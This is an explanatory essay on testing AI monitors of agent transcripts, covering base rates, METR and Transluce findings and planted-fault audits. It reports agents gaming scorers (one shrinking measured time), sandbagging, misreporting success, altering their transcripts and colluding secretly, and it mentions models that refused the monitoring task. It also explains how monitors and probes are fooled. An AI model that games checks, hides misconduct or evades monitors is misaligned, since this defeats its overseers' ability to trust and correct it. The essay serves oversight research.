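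Olken also tried inviting villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some villages handed out anonymous comment forms. On average, neither reduced missing spending much. The forms helped only when schools distributed them, because village officials otherwise steered them towards their own supporters. Letting an interpreter choose the sample that humans check creates the same problem.

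*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), which builds on Olken's experiment, found that villagers' participation substantially reduced missing spending, but only where there was no government audit. Sagan's point about shirking may apply here too, so an overseer shouldn't assume that combining human checks with a model's reading gives the sum of their separate benefits.

### AI readers on labelled transcripts

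AI readers can go through every transcript, leaving people to check whatever the readers flag. Hall and Thompson tested this arrangement in a pilot published in October 2026. They used METR's MALT transcripts, in which people had labelled misbehaviour, mainly reward hacking (cheating on a task) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The AI readers were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two older OpenAI models.

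A reader like this gives each transcript a suspicion score, and the overseer sets the threshold at which a person checks the transcript. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms. METR had earlier used a threshold that flags 5% of harmless transcripts, because it estimated that its staff could check about that many during an evaluation. At the same false-alarm rate, the best readers in Hall and Thompson's pilot caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

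METR's best monitors had caught 87% and 78% a year earlier. Newer models seem to have become better at spotting cheating but hardly any better at spotting sandbagging. METR suspects that many kinds of sandbagging don't show up in an agent's output, whereas cheating usually leaves traces in its code.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to do the task. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt might have worked, but they kept METR's wording so the two sets of results would be comparable. An overseer could easily overlook the gap that refusals leave. If an interpreter declines mainly the transcripts that involve hacking, the ones it reads will look safer than the whole set, so people should sample the refused transcripts separately.

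Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that the models they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case. Even this conclusion may be somewhat optimistic, because most of the sandbagging in MALT came from agents that METR had told to misbehave, and METR describes many of these examples as obvious. METR found no severe unprompted sandbagging.

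AI readers also miss some things that a person who knows programming would probably notice. In one of METR's examples, an agent had to make a program run faster and instead changed the clock so that the scorer would record a thousandth of the real time. The agent wrote in a code comment that it was shrinking the time the scorer measured. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero and praised the agent's valid optimisations.

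The pilot depended on people reading transcripts first. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 and presumed the other 8,229 harmless, though an estimated 6% of those were mislabelled. If a developer treated all 8,229 as harmless, an interpreter that caught 80% of the mislabelled transcripts and raised false alarms on 5% of the rest would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 9.5%. Slightly more than half of those apparent false alarms would be correct detections of mislabelled transcripts.

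### When most alarms are false

Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, most flagged transcripts can be harmless, because harmless transcripts usually far outnumber bad ones. Suppose an interpreter reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 500 (0.5%) are bad. It flags 400 of the bad transcripts (80%) and 4,975 of the 99,500 harmless ones (5%). People then have 5,375 flagged transcripts to check, and only about 7% of them contain a real problem.

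The next table shows how much the result depends on the share of bad transcripts, with the same interpreter and the same 100,000 transcripts.

| Bad transcripts | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 7.4% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 62% | 49,600 | 1,900 | 96% |

The last row uses the share of misbehaviour among the transcripts people reviewed for MALT. An interpreter that seems almost always right on such a test set can be wrong about most of its flags in ordinary use.

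Real rates are probably much closer to the top of the table. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to examine 8,600 sessions in which coding agents worked for real users. The study comes from Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems. In public data, about 2% of sessions contained severe cases of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained severe cases of an agent weakening the review of its work. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were between 0 and 0.1%.

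Checking all 5,375 flags at fifteen minutes each would take one person about eight months. More than nine in ten would be false alarms, so the checkers might well stop looking carefully, as the guards at Y-12 apparently did. The 94,625 transcripts that the interpreter passed would still include 100 bad ones. People would need to check about 2,800 of the passed transcripts at random for a 95% chance of finding even one bad one.

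A second reader can reduce the workload. If it dismisses 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real problems, about 860 flags remain, and 42% of them are real. Transluce used a similar second reader in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. The team first tried its instructions to the judge on 100 random sessions and revised them after people had checked the cases the judge called severe. GPT-5.6 Sol then made the best case for the agent's innocence before deciding whether the judge's verdict should stand, and people reviewed the disagreements.

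This is a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but it strongly favors leniency. Sol's charitable readings had already troubled METR, and here Sol had instructions to look for a charitable reading. A second reader that examines only flagged cases also can't catch anything the first reader missed.

False alarms complicate Hall and Thompson's more optimistic conclusion about measuring how common misbehaviour is. An overseer who knows both error rates can estimate the share of bad transcripts from the share that the interpreter flags:

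bad share = (flagged share − 5%) / (80% − 5%)

In the example, the interpreter flags 5.375% of transcripts, and the formula correctly estimates that 0.5% contain misbehaviour. That estimate assumes a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the true rate is 5.5%, the interpreter flags more transcripts and the formula gives 1.2%; if it is 4.5%, the interpreter flags fewer and the formula gives a share below zero. The method works well when misbehaviour is common, but when it is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can shift the estimate by more than the true share of misbehaviour.

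Human spot checks let an overseer estimate how many flagged transcripts contain real problems without trusting the interpreter's false-alarm rate. If people read a random 300 of the 5,375 flagged transcripts and find 22 real problems, the full set probably contains between 260 and 580. At fifteen minutes per transcript, reading the sample takes 75 hours, while reading the full set would take eight months of full-time work. The overseer still has to estimate how many problems the interpreter missed.

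### What people can judge in the time they have

A person can read a 5,000-token passage in about 15 minutes, which may be enough to confirm a problem if the interpreter points to the right passage. Clearing a transcript takes much longer, because the evidence could be anywhere in it. Reading one random passage from each of many transcripts saves time in checking for a persistent habit, such as an agent repeatedly overstating its success, but not in looking for a single malicious command. Suppose 7% of million-token transcripts contain a problem that shows up in only one 5,000-token passage. A random passage then has a 0.035% chance of showing the problem, so people would have to read about 8,600 passages for a 95% chance of finding one. That takes about 2,100 hours, as long as reading 42 transcripts in full, which would give the same chance. If signs of the problem run through a tenth of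 each bad transcript, about 430 passages are enough, and reading them takes just over 100 hours.

All of these numbers assume that readers recognise a problem when they see it. If they recognise only half of the bad transcripts they open, they need 85 checks instead of 42. Readers also raise false alarms. In 2,995 checks for a fault that affects one transcript in a thousand, a reader who wrongly objects to 1% of the harmless transcripts will report about 30 false alarms and three real faults.

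If two people read the same sample separately, comparing what they find can show how much each is missing. If each finds ten bad transcripts but only five are the same, each is probably missing about half of the bad ones. This estimate assumes their mistakes are independent, so it will be too low if neither can follow the agent's code.

Some cases are hard even for a careful reader with enough time. In one of Transluce's examples, an agent added a link to a web page and listed it under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had written the link into the code and the update had gone through, so its claim was reasonable but not verified. Transluce tells its judge to treat this as misbehaviour, but as a close call that could go either way if judged repeatedly. An overseer who asks people whether the agent was honest in a case like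 this will get different answers, but people should nearly all agree if asked whether the agent ever opened the page.

Sandbagging can be impossible to judge from a single transcript, so METR suggests comparing an agent's performance across many tasks. If an agent solves hard programming problems but fails easy ones on a particular subject, a person comparing the results has reason to investigate, even if no single transcript looks suspicious.

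## How can a chain be tested before anyone relies on it?

Serious faults are rare, so a random sample of transcripts checked by people will seldom contain one. An overseer can instead use planted cases to test whether a chain catches such faults. A planted case is a test item whose correct answer the overseer knows and the interpreter doesn't, such as a transcript with a malicious command inserted. If a chain passes 6 of 40 such transcripts as safe, it misses roughly 15% of faults of that kind. People would have to read about 6,000 transcripts to find six real examples of a fault that affects one transcript in a thousand.

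### A model with a planted objective

Researchers can also plant a fault in the audited model itself. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic did this. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which imitates human ratings and scores the chat model's answers. The team wanted a model that would do whatever it believed reward models liked, even when it knew that users wouldn't want it.

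The team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. They trained the model on made-up blog posts, paper abstracts and company memos describing these errors, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which training had never rewarded it for doing, and new errors described in its prompt. The team could therefore be fairly confident that the model had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits, which they needed to know to grade an audit. They also trained it to hide the objective when questioned.

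Four teams of people who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that had the model and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed to find the objective.

The successful teams all relied on finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. Some looked for sparse autoencoder features that were very active on those documents, and some got the model to reveal information by questioning it. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search of the data by meaning would also have worked. The audit therefore seems to be better evidence for the value of access than for the value of any particular tool, though four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few to settle either question.

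In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same task to AI auditing agents, some of which could use an NLA. The agents with an NLA found the root cause of the model's behaviour more effectively than agents with other tools. They could also succeed without the training data, and the NLA hadn't been trained on that data either. This is an advance on the human audit, because an outside investigator may never see the training data. The investigator still needs the model's activations, though, so an NLA wouldn't have helped the team that could only exchange messages.

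This is also better evidence for NLAs than a reconstruction score, because the researchers knew the right answer and could check whether the investigation reached it, even if the explanations got many details wrong.

### What a planted fault can't show

The planted objective was unrealistic in ways that made it both easier and harder to find. It depended on invented facts that a small set of documents stated outright, while a real objective might develop from many weak influences, with no such documents to find. But the researchers had also deliberately trained the model to hide the planted objective, which a developer wouldn't normally do.

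A real fault might also be hard to find in ways that the test's designers didn't plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, altered their transcripts. The people on Marks's teams had no reason to protect the model, so their success is encouraging about finding hidden objectives but is little evidence that a related interpreter would report one. A closer test of collusion would be to plant the same objective in both the audited model and the interpreter, then check whether the overseer still discovers it.

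An interpreter may also recognise a planted case and behave better than usual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that audited models recognise tests. The explanations suggested that a model suspected a test more often on test transcripts than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Both differences were in the expected direction, although nobody can directly check what a model suspects.

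A check that takes less work is to edit some harmless transcripts by the same process that creates the planted cases, but without adding a fault. If an unrelated model can tell the edited transcripts from untouched ones, the interpreter probably can too, and the overseer should improve the editing before trusting the results.

Test results also depend heavily on which faults the testers choose. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful made-up attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them.

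### Looking for collusion in activations

Researchers have also tested monitors on planted collusion. In NARCBench, a set of tests that Rose and colleagues published in 2026, some AI agents in a group secretly work together while the group discusses a decision. A linear probe scores each agent's activations, and the monitor combines the scores for the group. The combined scores separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC close to 1). This looked very promising because colluding agents can make every message look harmless.

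Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that most of this success came from how researchers had built the tests. They reused NARCBench's 50 scenarios to run 2,500 committee discussions, and added 1,476 discussions in which agents review a code change. In the committee task, three to eight copies of the model Qwen3-14B talk in public for four rounds and then vote between two options. The evidence supports one option, and the colluders have private instructions to push the other without anyone noticing. Two or more colluders also share a private channel.

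Scoring a discussion after the vote can make a detector look better than it is, because the result already reveals the colluders. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it detects nothing before the vote. Two language models that judged the public conversation scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every collusion attempt before the vote, including those that later fail.

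A more serious pitfall is that earlier researchers told every colluder to collude and no honest agent to do so, so a probe could score well by recognising the instruction, whatever the agent then decided. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman added "decliners", which received the same instruction plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to follow it. A probe built by NARCBench's method couldn't tell colluders from decliners (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of decliners.

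They then trained a stronger probe whose honest examples included decliners. It separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The probe had mostly been responding to the instruction or to the sentence about declining. The fall may be somewhat exaggerated, because the shortened context was unlike anything in the probe's training data. When they repeated the test with the code reviews and two other models, the AUROC after the removal was between 0.75 and 0.80.

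A test that leaves out decliners can make even a trivial method look good. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, message count and group size separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC was only 0.54 when it had to separate colluders from decliners.

Comparisons with monitors that read only the conversation can also mislead. With the threshold set so that 1% of honest discussions raised an alarm, the stronger probe caught 86% of attempts and the text monitors caught between 10% and 25%. Much of the probe's lead came from private text that the other monitors never had, so the gap doesn't show that they read the conversation badly. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. As a control, Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given every agent's public position in every round, and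 it caught only 5%. They treat this as a ceiling for monitors that read only the public record, but it can't be a strict one, since one of their own language-model judges caught 25%, presumably by using cues such as tone.

### What remains of the scores

Some signal remains after these controls. Mohsin and Rahman instructed another set of agents to collude but told them that the choice was theirs. They then trained a "decision probe" to separate the agents that colluded from those that refused. Because every agent had received the same instruction, the probe couldn't separate them by detecting the instruction.

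| Probe | AUROC, colluders against decliners | Same, instruction removed | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench's method | 0.46 | not reported | 6% |
| Stronger probe | 1.00 | 0.61 | 86% |
| Decision probe | 0.93 | 0.73 | 45% (best version) |

The decision probe seems to detect something about the choice itself, but it isn't ready for use as an alarm. If 100 of 100,000 discussions involved collusion, it would catch 45 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated in private for honest reasons, and more training examples didn't help.

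Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, so no prompt mentioned it. Both probes ranked these agents well above honestly trained ones, with AUROCs of 0.995 for the stronger probe and 0.93 for the decision probe. The thresholds worked much less well. The stronger probe flagged every group that contained agents with the goal, but also 21% to 28% of the groups without it. The decision probe raised no false alarms but flagged only 14% of the groups that contained such agents. The probes may also have been responding to some other trace of the training text rather than to a goal.

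This experiment comes closest to testing for an aim that an interpreter and the model it audits might share from training. A tendency that nobody instructed or deliberately trained is even less like the examples the probes learned from. On published conversations in which agents had colluded without instructions, the stronger probe scored 0.50, no better than chance. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89, because those agents had colluded openly in their messages. If copies of a model share a tendency without showing it in their messages, both methods might have very little to detect.

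These probes could be more useful against a different threat, in which an audited model leaves an instruction to the interpreter somewhere in a long transcript. A probe on the interpreter's activations might respond to such an instruction even when the wording is new. It would also raise an alarm if the interpreter read the instruction and ignored it, but an overseer would want to know about the instruction anyway. Mohsin and Rahman likewise suggest using their stronger probe where the monitor can't see the instruction, for instance after someone has hacked an agent.

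### Who does the testing

Both the probes and the NLAs need activations, which the developer of a closed model doesn't usually share, so an outsider who wants to run these tests generally has to work inside the company.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, has proposed what such outsiders should check. In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn set out six claims about a developer's monitors for independent evaluators to test. The first three are coverage (monitors run everywhere the developer uses its agents internally), capability (they would detect agents running inside the company but outside its control), and trust (the monitors themselves are trusted). Together, the six claims are meant to establish whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor, and whether the developer would disclose the incident appropriately. They don't cover sandboxes or other ways of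 limiting the damage.

Planted cases are good evidence of a monitor's capability, but they can't establish coverage, because even a monitor that catches every fault it reads will miss faults in agents whose transcripts it never receives. To check coverage, an evaluator needs a list of running agents from a source other than the monitoring system. Trust is even harder to establish, because a monitor related to the agents it reads could do well on planted cases but be lenient when the misconduct is real.

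Apollo Research also argues that testing only a finished model comes too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 leading AI companies promised to give outsiders "employee-like" access to examine how they train, test and use their models.

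Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies model internals. The pilots differ in scope and in the right to publish.

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are examining whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including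 evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are narrower. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each member of the team. Transluce has editorial control and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. OpenAI can request redactions, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report.

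The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an unreleased research model, so under these terms Transluce could have told the public very little about them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the pilots fall short of the pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had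 narrowed its pilot, which could leave some of its questions unanswered.

These arrangements are still clearly better than tests through a public interface. But the developer chooses the assessors, as the factories in Gujarat did, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be lenient. Short visits are also a weakness because a developer can replace a monitor the week after the evaluators leave. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

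### A test plan for one chain

Suppose an interpreter from the same model family as an overnight coding agent writes a verdict and a short explanation for each of the agent's transcripts. A second model reads the explanations and passes the worrying ones to the engineer who oversees the agent. Real chains can be longer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation before the human response.

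Someone who didn't build the chain should run the tests and write down beforehand what would count as a failure, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. Mohsin and Rahman did this for many of their experiments.

The tester plants faults in real transcripts, using several methods to create them. With 30 faults from each of four methods, an interpreter might catch 29, 28, 27 and 12. That is 80% overall, but it misses more than half of the faults from the last method, so the tester should report the result for each method separately.

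Each fault also needs a harmless version. For example, the agent might find a note telling it to copy customer data in both transcripts, but obey it in one and refuse in the other. An interpreter that flags both equally often is responding to the note rather than to what the agent did. If the chain is meant to give early warning, the transcript containing the fault should stop before the damage becomes obvious.

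A test of the chain should measure what the engineer decides. If the interpreter flags 90 of 100 faults, the second model passes on 80% of those, and the engineer acts on 75% of what arrives, the chain has stopped only 54 faults.

The tester gives the same transcripts to an interpreter from another model family, in a fresh conversation and with a prompt that suits it. Because the two interpreters may differ in ability as well as in bias toward related agents, a comparison on one agent can't separate the two effects. A better test plants the same faults in transcripts from two agents, one related to each interpreter. The table shows made-up catch rates.

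| | Company's own agent | Outside agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current interpreter (related to the company's agent) | 70% | 85% |
| Outside interpreter (related to the outside agent) | 75% | 72% |

On the company's own agent, the outside interpreter seems only 5 points better than the current one. The current interpreter does 15 points worse on that agent, its relative, than on the outside agent, and the outside interpreter does 3 points worse on its own relative. If being related to the agent lowers both interpreters' performance equally, the effect is half of 15 + 3, or 9 points. The 5-point gap understates this effect because the current interpreter is otherwise 4 points better. With 100 faults in each of the four groups, the 95% interval for the effect is roughly 1 to 17 points, so a precise estimate needs several hundred faults per group.

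If both interpreters are lenient, the tester can delete the agent's stated reasons from the transcripts and run the interpreters again on the edited versions. If they then catch more faults, that would suggest the agent's reasons had been misleading them. METR couldn't establish this about Sol in its investigation.

The tester can have an unrelated model rewrite the interpreter's explanations, then count how often the second model changes its decision. Rewriting can also blur honest content, so an unrelated reader should judge both versions for comparison. If the second model changes 24 of 200 decisions and the unrelated reader changes 8, the second model was probably responding to something in the original wording that the reader didn't use. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a code carried by meaning can survive rewriting, as it did in the loan summaries. The tester should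 also check the explanations of planted cases against the known faults.

Human readers can check a random sample of the transcripts the interpreter called safe. Before seeing the interpreter's account of a transcript, they write down what the agent did. The tester adds transcripts with planted faults to measure how many faults the readers miss. Suppose they find 7 of 10 planted faults, and 2 real ones among 60 ordinary transcripts. If they miss real faults at the same rate, the true number among the 60 is probably nearer 3. A sample this small gives little information about rare faults, but it can reveal a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant, which the tester can add to the next round.

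The tester should repeat the planted cases whenever the company changes a model or a prompt anywhere in the chain. The tester should keep some cases secret for these repeat tests, because a developer that has seen them all can tune the interpreter to pass.
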